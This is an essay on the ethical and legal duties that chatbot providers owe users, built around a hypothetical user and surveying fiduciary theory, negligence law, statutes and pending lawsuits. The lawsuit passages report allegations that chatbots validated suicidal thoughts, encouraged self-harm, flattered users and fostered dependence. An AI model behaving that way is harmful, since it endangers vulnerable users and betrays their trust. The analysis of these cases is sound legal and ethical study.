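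Earp and colleagues' theory sorts what people expect of a relationship into four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Care means helping in response to need without expecting a particular return, while transaction means keeping track of what each person gives and receives. Friends are supposed to provide care and avoid transaction. In earlier research on an American sample, such expectations predicted people's moral judgments about behaviour in different relationships better than social closeness or genetic relatedness did. Earp and colleagues say the theory describes people's expectations but doesn't show that they are right. A provider can still use it to predict what its users will expect.

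Maya's assistant is hard to classify because nobody gave it a single role. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) points out that the user of a general assistant may treat it as a secretary one moment and an adviser or confidant the next. A young person learning to code may start telling her AI tutor about her troubles. The product's label is therefore a poor guide to the kind of relationship it has with its user. The table compares four human roles with the assistant as Maya uses it. "Clinician" here means a doctor or nurse who diagnoses or treats illness. The example of a fiduciary is a lawyer, though doctors and therapists can have fiduciary duties too.

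| | Friend | Therapist | Clinician | Fiduciary (a lawyer) | Maya's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What creates the duty | Shared history and mutual concern | Accepting a client | Accepting a patient | Taking charge of a client's interests | Her dependence, and a design that invites it |
| What it demands | Concern for her own sake, and help in need | Skilled attention within firm boundaries | Competent diagnosis and treatment | Loyalty to her interests over the lawyer's own | Disputed |
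| What limits it | The friend's own life and other ties | The aims of the therapy | Competence, and the patient's right to refuse | The matter the client has entrusted | The provider's design and what the user asks for |
| Training and licence | Neither | Usually training; licensing varies by place | Both | Both | Wide knowledge from text, no licence |
| Consent | Informal and mutual | Agreement to a course of therapy | Informed consent to treatment | An agreement to act | Terms accepted at sign-up, perhaps unread |
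| Reciprocity | Expected | None beyond the fee | None beyond the fee | None beyond the fee | None beyond any subscription |
| An end to the session | The friend gets tired | A fixed hour | The appointment ends | The meeting ends | None unless someone designs one |
| Confidentiality | A matter of trust | A professional duty with exceptions | A professional duty with exceptions | A professional duty, backed by legal privilege | The provider's policy and general privacy law |

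Maya's relationship with the assistant is one-sided, like a relationship with a professional. She can talk about herself for an hour without having to ask how its week has been. With a professional, that imbalance comes with a revocable licence, a confidentiality rule and time-limited sessions. Columbia's article makes a similar point about companions in general, whose users get the emotional feel of a service without its safeguards.

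Manzini and colleagues doubt that accepting the terms at first use can count as consent to everything a general assistant later becomes. They take three conditions for consent from medical ethics: the person must have the capacity to decide, must decide voluntarily, and must know the relevant facts. Maya may have met all three when she signed up for help with spreadsheets, but she couldn't have known then that she would be discussing her divorce with the same software.

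Their own test doesn't require anyone to pick a role. They call a relationship appropriate if it doesn't violate any of four values drawn from human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. These values can conflict. The nightly conversations might benefit Maya by helping her sleep, but hold back her flourishing if the assistant agrees with every complaint and she never has to consider her ex-husband's side. Her autonomy would suffer if she became so attached that she could not easily stop, especially if the company took advantage of that. They assign care to the developer, who should respond to needs that users have come to depend on the product to meet.

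Manzini and colleagues suggest therapists' professional norms as a possible template, because these combine friendliness with steps to keep an emotional distance. They argue that when people depend on an assistant for things essential to a happy life, the moral reasons behind therapists' duties plausibly apply to its developers too, but they don't claim that the duties themselves bind developers directly. They also admit that any comparison with a human role is difficult, since some users turn to an AI because it isn't human and may want something that no human role provides.

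### Fiduciary design

Erickson argues that a company that designs a chatbot to behave like a human adviser thereby acquires an adviser's duties of care and loyalty. This goes further than Manzini and colleagues, who borrow the reasons behind professional duties but not the duties themselves. The argument starts with surgeons, whom the law binds tightly because a patient can't tell whether an operation is necessary, so an unscrupulous surgeon could sell her one that isn't. A chatbot's user is similarly exposed, because she can't see what the company rewards and the chatbot's manner suggests that it understands her and knows what it is talking about.

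Under "fiduciary design", a company could still try to make its product engaging, but not at the expense of the user's interests. The assistant would admit uncertainty, gently question a bad impulse, protect what the user confided, and disclose conflicts of interest. It would also change its behaviour when the user showed signs of distress. Honest mistakes wouldn't breach the duty, just as a parent can act in a child's best interests and still get things wrong.

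Erickson rejects the objection that a chatbot is a tool and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool such as a stove. Unlike a stove, a chatbot gives guidance on every part of a person's life, adapts to her psychology and uses human signals to build a relationship, and in any case the company can owe the duty. This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on the human signals. A provider could make its assistant curt, remove the word "I", and claim that it now sells only a tool. Maya might rely on the curt version just as much, and on Goodin's account she would then have much the same claim as before. This is a reason to base the duty on dependence as well as design.

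Erickson answers the objection that such duties are unworkable or would hold back the industry by saying that law firms and medical offices could have objected too, yet they manage. The precedent is encouraging, but a lawyer acts for a limited number of clients, on matters the clients have defined, and can ask for the documents. Maya's assistant serves a vast number of people on any subject they raise, and knows only what they choose to type. Erickson also accepts that people's idea of their best interests may differ between, say, Nigeria and Germany. Rules against selling confidences are much easier to follow with so many users than an instruction to do what is best for each one.

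The autonomy objection is that a loyal adviser may become bossy. Someone who asks for the best vape might be lectured about the harm to her lungs. Erickson's AI fiduciary would answer her, perhaps with a warning, and would refuse only egregious requests. To decide which requests to refuse, it might consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it would affect anyone else. Erickson concedes that this leaves hard cases to judgment. Human fiduciaries face hard cases too, but a doctor can usually find out more about the patient before deciding.

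### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

Erickson's proposal develops an older idea from Jack Balkin, an American law professor. His *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* argued that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because they know a great deal about their users, who depend on them and can't check what they do. He concluded that these companies should owe their users duties about how they use that information, though narrower duties than a doctor's. Because Balkin's argument rests on information and power, even a search engine with no personality could be an information fiduciary. Erickson's argument rests instead on a design that presents the system as an attentive adviser. Maya's assistant qualifies on both grounds, since it holds her confidences and sounds as if it cares about them.

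Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes money by holding users' attention and exploiting their data, what is good for shareholders is often bad for users, and the directors can't be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen feared that the duty to users would be weak in practice, and that a comforting label would distract lawmakers from changing the business model.

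The conflict is real, but it doesn't make every duty to users impossible. Directors may not break the law to please shareholders, so a legal duty to users would limit how the company could pursue profit, just as safety rules limit a carmaker. The criticism does show that the duty must be specific enough to enforce. Most American states don't allow outside investors to own law firms, usually on the grounds that investors might compromise a lawyer's independence. Erickson cites law firms as a precedent but leaves out this protection.

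How badly the interests conflict also depends on how the company earns money. If Maya pays a flat monthly fee, a three-hour conversation adds to the company's computing costs without bringing in extra revenue that night, but the habit may make her less likely to cancel. If the company earns more the longer she stays, it loses revenue whenever she follows a suggestion to go to bed.

### Borrowing from family law

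Huntington (2025), in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, calls AI companionship a new kind of relationship and looks to family law for guidance. She draws on family law, without proposing to treat chatbots as relatives, because it recognises that close relationships make people vulnerable and intervenes when one party uses greater power to abuse another. With AI companions, the more powerful party is the technology company.

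Her approach changes what a regulator would look for. Many early rules require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, which helps users who might mistake it for a person. Huntington thinks the greater danger is that people become attached to chatbots as they do to other people, which can happen even when they know the chatbot isn't human. According to Columbia's article, regulators drawing on family law might ask whether the design lets users detach, tells them clearly that the empathy is synthetic, and contains safeguards against over-reliance and coercive or abusive intimacy. Huntington (2026) adds that companions marketed for therapy should face the same gatekeeping as mental health experts, who need training and a licence.

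These proposals would help a lonely fourteen-year-old more than they would help Maya. Family law gives children special protection, and Huntington notes that people accept regulation aimed at minors more readily than regulation aimed at adults. Maya's provider never marketed its assistant as a therapist, so a licensing rule that depended on marketing wouldn't protect her. Huntington (2026), in *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, also asks whether therapy bots should have to report abuse that children disclose to them, and whether a person could name an AI companion as the proxy who makes her medical decisions when she can't. Family law can't settle these questions by analogy to human therapists and proxies, because its rules for them rely on being able to hold them to account.

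The question about leaving is the most useful part of Huntington. A friend's company is no less valuable because it is hard to give up, but it is a concern when a maker deliberately makes a product hard to give up. This concern applies to Maya even though she is an adult and bought a work tool.

### Harcourt's objection

Harcourt would resist any attempt to find a human role for a chatbot. Following the philosopher Cora Diamond, he argues that our idea of a human being comes from many shared attitudes. We give one another names that place us in families, we treat the dead with solemnity, we don't see each other as food, and we know that we were born and will die. He thinks it obvious that these attitudes create no fellowship with a machine, however well it produces sentences.

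Many teenagers find a chatbot easier to confide in than a therapist. A chatbot has no waiting list and doesn't lose patience, and users don't have to worry that it has a family, prefers another client, or might die before the therapy is finished. Harcourt explains the appeal by arguing that users have separated one desire, such as the wish to be free of anxiety, from a complex human relationship and found something that satisfies only that desire. He calls this "instrumentalization" and compares it to pornography. But he says people who use pornography surely know they aren't in a real relationship, while many chatbot users don't seem to understand what is happening.

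He proposes teaching them. Schools might ask pupils whether a chatbot is "making time" to see them, or whether it is being patient when it talks for three hours without a change of mood. He guesses that pupils would eventually answer no. Some would still choose the chatbot, knowing that they were choosing a convenience.

Harcourt is persuasive about friendship, and he gives designers a reason to be careful with language. An assistant that tells Maya it has made time for her teaches her a wrong answer to his questions. But his remedy works only to the extent that attachment depends on a mistaken belief. Maya could answer all of his questions correctly and still open the app again at midnight, just as Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write ELIZA and still wanted to talk to it in private.

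Teaching users to see an AI as a tool also doesn't release its maker from responsibility. Harcourt doesn't suggest otherwise, and in a longer version of the essay he says better guardrails are clearly needed alongside education.

### Which duties transfer to Maya's assistant

The therapist's role is the most useful model. The assistant hears much of what a therapist would hear from Maya, and she has come to depend on it in some of the same ways, although it isn't treating her. The company therefore owes her a therapist's restraint. The assistant can be warm, but it shouldn't feign attachment or try to make her need it more, and it should take signs of danger seriously. It also has a clinician's duty to recognise when a problem is beyond its competence and direct her to someone qualified. It has no duty to diagnose or treat her, because it has neither a licence nor her informed consent, and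 it would wrong her by posing as someone who had both.

The company takes on a fiduciary's prohibitions, so it must not exploit her confidences or her loneliness for its own gain at her expense. A general duty to pursue her best interests is harder to justify, because she has never put the company in charge of them. But if she asked the assistant to manage her savings or negotiate the sale of the house, she would be entrusting it with a specific task, and the company should then owe her full loyalty in that matter.

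Very little about friendship applies to the relationship between an assistant and its user. The assistant should be honest with her, but a stranger should be too. It can't want her to be happy for her own sake, and it has no reason to favour her over the next user. She also owes it nothing, so she can leave in the middle of a conversation and never come back, which would be unkind to a friend.

Most of these duties had hardly begun to apply in week one, when Maya was asking about spreadsheets. They grew as she came to rely on the assistant and as its design encouraged her to. The company can limit them by clearly warning users before they come to rely on it, as the hotel can with a sign that parents will see before their children get into the water. A sentence in the terms of service, which Maya accepted to format a budget, doesn't count as such a warning.

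## Checking what courts and statutes already require

A court would enforce only part of what the company morally owes Maya. A judge can hold the company only to duties that come from a statute or from judge-made law, chiefly negligence and product liability. Families and state governments have brought dozens of suits against chatbot companies on these grounds. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets, found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held such a company liable for a death or an injury.

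### How a court decides whether a duty exists

In most negligence cases nobody argues about duty. A driver who hits a cyclist owed her care because courts settled that long ago, so the parties argue about whether he was careless. Chatbots are new enough that a judge may have to decide from general considerations whether a duty exists. California's courts, which are hearing many of the suits against OpenAI, take theirs from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). In that case, a tenant knew that a tap in her bathroom was cracked but didn't warn a guest, who cut his hand on it. The state's Supreme Court began with a general duty to take ordinary care and said that judges should make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. It told them to consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy the conduct was, whether a duty would prevent future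 harm, and how a duty would burden the defendant and affect the community.

Foreseeability favours the users. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's own figures, which imply more than a million conversations about suicide on ChatGPT every week, so the company should expect some users to be in danger. The connection between conduct and harm is harder to show, because many things contribute to a suicide. Policy could favour either side. A duty would give companies a reason to test their products on people in distress, but a company that feared lawsuits might also make its assistant refuse to discuss sadness, leaving Maya with less help than before.

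American law generally imposes no duty to rescue on a person who didn't create the danger, such as a passer-by at a drowning. It also generally imposes no duty to control what someone else does. The exception is a special relationship, such as the one between a hotel and its guest. Claimants therefore argue that the chatbot was a source of the danger because it flattered the user, encouraged him and kept him talking, while companies argue that the user was already in danger when he arrived.

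OpenAI makes an argument of the second kind in a Florida suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The suit concerns harm to a third person, as did *Tarasoff*, the California case about a therapist whose patient threatened someone. The argument would be weaker against Maya, who told the assistant about her own hopelessness. The company could still reply that telling its software is not the same as telling the company.

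### Why claimants also plead a defective product

To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to prove that the company behaved carelessly. Under strict product liability, she has to prove that a defect in the product caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless, so she doesn't have to reconstruct what the engineers knew and when. Claimants usually plead both, in case one fails.

Strict liability covers products but not services. A patient injured by a faulty pacemaker can sue its maker without proving carelessness, but a patient injured by a surgeon's slip must prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of care. Both sides in a chatbot lawsuit therefore have a strong interest in whether the court treats the chatbot as a product or a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT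 a "software-based service" in its filings.

Courts disagreed in earlier suits against social media companies. In 2023 a California state court dismissed a negligent design claim because it considered Facebook, which connects its users, more like a service than a product. That year a federal court declined to classify whole platforms and looked at each disputed function separately.

Judges are also reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covered the book as a physical object but not the information in it. A chatbot company can argue that its chatbot's replies are the same kind of information, so claimants focus on features such as age checks, memory and the lack of session limits.

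This distinction would affect Maya's claim. If a memory feature kept her week-six remark out of the new chat, she could call that a design defect. If she complained only that the answer was unwise, the company would say she was suing over words.

To show a design defect, a claimant often points to a safer design the maker could have used. National Law Review says this may be difficult with a language model, and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why such a system chooses certain words over others. This is a real difficulty for a single sentence of output, but a much smaller one for a session limit or a memory setting, which engineers write as ordinary software and could have written differently.

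### Careless advice in English and Canadian law

A separate line of English and Canadian cases covers people who rely on careless advice. It began with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which a bank gave an advertising agency a favourable report on a client that later failed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The bank was not liable because it had stated that it gave the report "without responsibility".

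Wills, in *Care for Chatbots*, applies this doctrine to people who are harmed by relying on a language model. They cannot sue the model, so they have to identify a person who made the statement through it. Wills suggests looking for whoever controls the system, and says that understanding how it works should count for more than owning the hardware it runs on. Under that test, Maya's provider could not avoid responsibility by renting its computers from another company.

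A harder problem is that the law assumes a person who responds to someone knows something about what they said or did. But a language model lets a company respond to Maya without any employee reading her message. Wills proposes redefining "knowledge" so that a company can owe a duty when its model gives someone individual advice, even if no human read what that person wrote. Without some such change, a company could reduce its legal exposure by making sure that no employee reads what users write.

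Wills also finds it unresolved whether a company breaches its duty if it uses a reckless process, such as releasing a model without testing it, but gives an answer that a careful adviser might have given. A court could find that the company breached its duty but the breach caused no harm, or that there was no breach. The choice affects whether relying on a language model can itself count as careless.

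Wong's article in *Counsel* magazine starts from two 2021 UK Supreme Court decisions that set out six questions for a new kind of negligence case: (1) whether negligence law covers this kind of harm, (2) which risks the defendant's duty was meant to guard against, (3) whether the defendant breached that duty, (4) whether the breach in fact caused the loss, (5) whether the loss is connected to the purpose of the duty, and (6) whether there is any other reason, such as remoteness, to deny recovery. Wong expects the second question, about the scope of the duty, to be the hardest to answer in chatbot cases.

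The answer depends partly on how the provider describes its product. If it sells an "intelligent assistant", a court might expect the standard of a human secretary. Wong doubts that a general disclaimer would eliminate the duty, since it wouldn't do so for a human who gave detailed medical advice for a fee. But he also doubts that a provider should be responsible for every claim its chatbot makes, because users can trick chatbots into claiming almost anything. He expects courts to settle between these positions by considering the purpose of the various statements. The only decision he finds directly on point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the tribunal found a duty without citing authority for it.

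Maya's case is a poor fit for the law on negligent statements, which usually deals with wrong information, such as a bad valuation or a mistaken fare rule. The assistant's reply in week seven could be accurate and still dangerous to give her. Her lawyers would have to argue that advice can be careless because of who receives it, and Wills's point about individual advice would help them.

### What American courts have decided

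The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product. Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

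In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet from the case and rejected a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let the remaining claims proceed. According to Moen, she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed within it, and she pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after this ruling. That is fair, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

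Conway also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, thinks whether it is speech may be the most important issue, and argues that the First Amendment does protect it. If he is right, most tort claims, including negligence, would probably fail unless the chatbot's words met the demanding test for inciting violence. This seems too sweeping, since doctors also give advice in words and patients can sue them when that advice is careless. But a judge who thought a chatbot more like a book than a doctor might accept his argument. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow suing over the Florida State shooting is contesting the same defence.

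Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from civil claims over material that other people publish on them. It has helped social media companies, but it applies less clearly to chatbots because the provider's own model writes the replies.

The *Garcia* court never answered these questions on the evidence. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and in October the plaintiffs dismissed the case "with prejudice", so they cannot bring it again. Moen found that other families' suits against Character.AI ended in the same global settlement. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October after the lawsuits and significant revenue struggles.

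Most of the pending suits by families are against OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and cites problems he already had. It also says ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted.

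If the evidence confirms that the system recommended a crisis line 100 times, that will help OpenAI show it took some care. It could also help the parents, because it would mean the system had detected the danger each time. A jury might then ask whether a reasonable company would have kept relying on the same response after it had failed so often. Mondaq noted in early 2026 that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

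A San Francisco court now manages *Raine* and similar suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the claimants, explains in its *Case Update* that the suits came from several counties and raise common questions about GPT-4o, the model most of them concern. Coordination lets one judge handle the shared issues before trial, but it does not decide who is right. The February 2026 order covered twelve cases. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

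The newest claimant in that account is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Mathias first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions. His father alleges that it later acted as a philosophy mentor, and that when Mathias spoke of suicide, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. The allegations remain unproven, but they describe the same gradual move Maya made, from using a chatbot as a tool to confiding in it.

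*Shamblin v. OpenAI*, another of the coordinated cases, resembles hers more closely in one respect. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs allege in their negligence claim that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about the user's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them. They also argue, under unfair competition law, that the company was in effect practising psychotherapy without a licence.

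Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after hundreds of hours with ChatGPT. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, his estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his belief that people close to him were plotting to kill him, and that memory features deepened his psychosis by carrying earlier conversations into later ones. The complaint in *Shamblin*, by contrast, is that the company held information and did not act on it. A provider could not answer both complaints just by changing how much it stores.

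OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because a related case over the mother's death was already in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his reasoning that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that it might have known of a risk of self-harm but not of a risk to others, or the reverse. His order concerned only which court should hear the case. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided, after hearing evidence, that a chatbot company owed a user a duty of care.

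State attorneys general have sued on grounds that largely avoid the question of a duty of care. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and they cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that it meant to make users dependent. A deception claim depends on whether the company's statements were true, so a state can win without establishing what the company owed to any particular user.

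Kentucky has sued Character.AI. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the newly unredacted complaint, which includes 2025 conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safeguards. Other providers are now being sued too. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reported in November on a suit in which North Carolina parents allege that their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's AI.

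### What statutes and codes demand

Legislators have moved faster than judges. California, New York and Australia introduced enforceable rules for chatbots between August and November 2025. Fraser and colleagues sort such rules into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep some users out or stop some outputs. Relational measures address users' unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Accountability measures make the provider answer to a body such as a court or regulator.

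| | California (SB 243) | New York (SB 3008) | Australia (industry safety code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Companion chatbots, probably including general-purpose assistants | AI companions; unclear for general-purpose assistants | Services that can generate or give access to harmful content |
| Locks and blocks | Detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services; limit sexual material for minors | Detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services | Age checks where the risk of restricted content is high; age checks or other safeguards where it is medium |
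| Relational measures | Tell children, and adults who might be misled, that the chatbot isn't human | Tell all users at the start and every three hours | Few explicit measures |
| Accountability | Injured users can sue; the provider publishes its suicide protocol and reports on it every year | Enforceable in court, without California's annual report | Complaints system, annual reports, safety staff, and penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars |

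New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as efficiency or research. California's law covers more systems because it exempts those "used only for" such purposes. ChatGPT would not qualify for California's exemption, because people do not use it only for work. Fraser and colleagues argue that other legislators should follow California, because many of the worst reported cases involved general-purpose assistants.

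Australia's code instead targets restricted material, such as pornography or content about self-harm. Industry drafted it, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, approves and enforces it. Providers must have qualified people assess in writing the risk that a service will expose users to this material. The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to comply and must give users a way to complain. Through these platforms, the code reaches small developers whom a regulator might never find on its own. But it contains little about users who become dependent on a chatbot that never produces restricted material.

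Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI's voluntary measures go further on relationships than any of the three laws. The measures include moving a severely distressed user to a less emotive model and letting parents receive an alert about a child. But nobody outside the company can enforce them or see how consistently it applies them.

The United States has no comparable federal rule. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care towards minors and to require companies to demonstrate reasonable care by testing their products and publishing the results. It points out that Character.AI's technology will probably survive the bankruptcy, because Disney has opened the bidding for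 a licence at 20 million dollars. Compensation after harm has occurred can do little about a product that has already passed to a new owner, which is a good argument for requiring tests before release.

### The case for an open-ended duty

Fraser and colleagues would keep the specific rules and add a general duty of care. They argue that a list of forbidden outputs cannot cover harms that build up over months of individually harmless messages. They also compare these harms to pollution, because the company keeps the revenue from heavy use while the user, her family and the public health service deal with the harm. Many areas of law already place heavier obligations on people who profit from someone else's reliance, and the general duty would extend that principle to chatbot companies.

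The obvious objection is that a company cannot comply with a duty that nobody has defined. Its engineers need to know what to build and its insurers what they are covering. Fraser and colleagues expect strong pressure for specific rules, because that pressure has prevailed before. The United Kingdom set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but in effect enacted a set of fairly specific rules, and a platform that follows them is protected from liability.

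They answer that courts could limit the duty with familiar ideas such as reasonableness, and that regulators and companies could write guidance together and keep revising it. Following the guidance would not by itself show that a company had met its duty. This answer is convincing for a duty of reasonable care. Carmakers and hospitals work under a duty that no statute spells out completely, and they comply by testing, keeping records and watching what competitors do. The answer is less convincing for a duty to act in users' best interests, because a provider often can't know what those interests are.

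A regulator that can fine a company millions should give clearer warning of what it will punish than a court that awards damages for one past injury after seeing the evidence. A legislature could reasonably attach fines to the specific rules and leave the open-ended duty to be enforced through lawsuits by people who were harmed. It could also treat compliance with the guidance as evidence of care without making it a complete defence.

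### What the law now requires of Maya's provider

If Maya lives in California, SB 243 probably covers her assistant even though she first used it for work. The provider must have and publish a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to crisis services. Her remark about hopelessness may count as suicidal ideation, depending on what she wrote. The requirement doesn't clearly oblige the provider to connect that remark in week six with an ordinary-looking question in week seven. The provider doesn't have to keep reminding her that the assistant is software, because she is an adult and knows.

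In New York, the provider could argue that it designed and marketed the assistant mainly for productivity, in which case the companion law might not apply to Maya. In Australia, the code would mostly protect children, though she could use the complaints system. The kind of federal duty that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would not cover her, because she is 34.

That leaves negligence and product liability, and courts have not settled whether the provider owes Maya a duty under either. If she came to harm, her lawyers would ask for the record of every conversation since the divorce, and for any internal test that showed the assistant losing track of a warning when the user opened a new chat. If the provider had advertised that the assistant recognises distress across conversations, a state attorney general could also sue over that claim, even if no court had decided whether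 the provider owed Maya a duty of care.

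## Setting the standard of care for a given product and user

A duty to take reasonable care is too general for an engineer to build from. Two engineers could read "be careful with users in distress", build assistants that treat the same user quite differently, and both believe they had complied. A written standard has to describe a situation, what the system should do in it, and how someone else could tell if it didn't. For example, when a user who has recently mentioned hopelessness asks about changing a medicine, the assistant should answer the question and also ask how the user is. A reply that does only one of these fails. A reviewer can check replies against this rule, and critics can argue with it more easily than with "be careful".

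### Whose conduct to compare it with

In the English case *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears. The court held him to the standard of a careful jeweller, not a surgeon. Maya, likewise, went to a general-purpose assistant, not a psychiatrist. But jewellers had been piercing ears for a long time, while general-purpose assistants are too new to have settled customs, so their providers have to borrow a standard from some older role.

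The standard we apply to a decent friend suits much of what Maya needs late at night, which is attention and honesty, and the assistant often sounds like a friend. But that standard is too low for questions about drug interactions, because nobody blames a friend for getting those wrong. Erickson argues for a standard "commensurate with their capabilities and access", and an assistant that can explain pharmacology in detail can't be excused for ignorance the way a friend can.

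A trained crisis-line volunteer's position is closer to the assistant's. Crisis lines teach lay people to listen, to ask directly whether a caller is thinking of suicide, and to pass on cases they can't manage. Volunteers talk to strangers, often by text, and don't diagnose anyone. However, a person who contacts a crisis line has signalled that she is in trouble, whereas Maya's assistant has to notice it while helping with spreadsheets. The volunteer can also turn to a supervisor.

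OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a 2025 update to ChatGPT, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the test described in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Clinicians are good judges of what the assistant writes because they can spot a harmful reply that would look fine to anyone else. Modeling the assistant's role on theirs is riskier. A psychiatrist who gives a patient a timetable for coming off a drug has read the patient's notes and will see her again, which the assistant can't do.

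The last candidate is a careful engineer. The company's staff design the product, test it and fix what goes wrong, but they don't talk to Maya. A court could fairly compare them with careful people who do similar work on other products. Engineers also have to consider everyone who might send the same message, because the way the model answers it is in effect a policy. But engineering practice offers little guidance on what makes a reply kind or wise.

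The provider can apply more than one standard. It can hold the assistant to the volunteer's standard when a user is in distress, the assistant's medical statements to the clinician's standard, and its own testing to the engineer's.

### When a user is owed more care

The House of Lords held in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951) that an employer must consider what it knows about a particular worker. Mr Paris, a garage hand, was already blind in one eye when a chip of metal flew into the other. The council didn't usually give goggles to men doing that job, but the judges held that it should have considered how much worse an eye injury would be for him. Maya's remark in week six has a similar effect, because an answer that was careful enough for an unknown user may no longer be careful enough for her.

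The American judge Learned Hand put this kind of reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 people who ask how to stop an antidepressant are in danger, but 1 in 20 of those who mentioned hopelessness the week before. If asking how they are helps the same proportion of those in danger in both groups, it does 50 times as much good per person in the second group. A provider that thought the question worth ten seconds of everyone's time should think it worth 500 seconds of Maya's, which is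 more than eight minutes and long enough for a proper conversation. The formula can't put a value on a life, and B has to include the irritation or shame of users whom the assistant wrongly treats as suicidal. Still, it shows why a provider shouldn't give everyone the same reply.

The product's manner also matters. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) reviews research showing that people apply social expectations even to simple machines. In one example, shoppers felt publicly shamed by a self-checkout machine, although they knew it had no such intention. The paper suggests that a tactless remark is more likely to hurt if the system has been acting as the user's friend or therapist, and may hurt more if the system seems to ignore something sensitive the user told it earlier. A provider that gives its assistant a warm persona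 therefore creates more ways for the assistant to fail.

Minors are the clearest case of vulnerable users. PulseAugur's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT model spec with new safety principles for teens* summarizes OpenAI's separate principles for users under 18, which call for stronger guardrails on riskier topics and for encouraging teenagers to seek support offline. The table shows how a provider might combine these considerations.

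| Product and user | Why the standard rises | What a careful provider would add |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant, a single factual question | Nothing known about the user | Accurate information and the usual safety warnings |
| The same assistant, a user who confides in it nightly | She relies on it, and the provider can see that she does | Attention to her mood, and no pressure to stay |
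| The same user after a remark about hopelessness | A known risk of grave harm | A direct question about her safety, and later answers that take the remark into account |
| Companion chatbot | The product invites confidences | The same attention from the first conversation |
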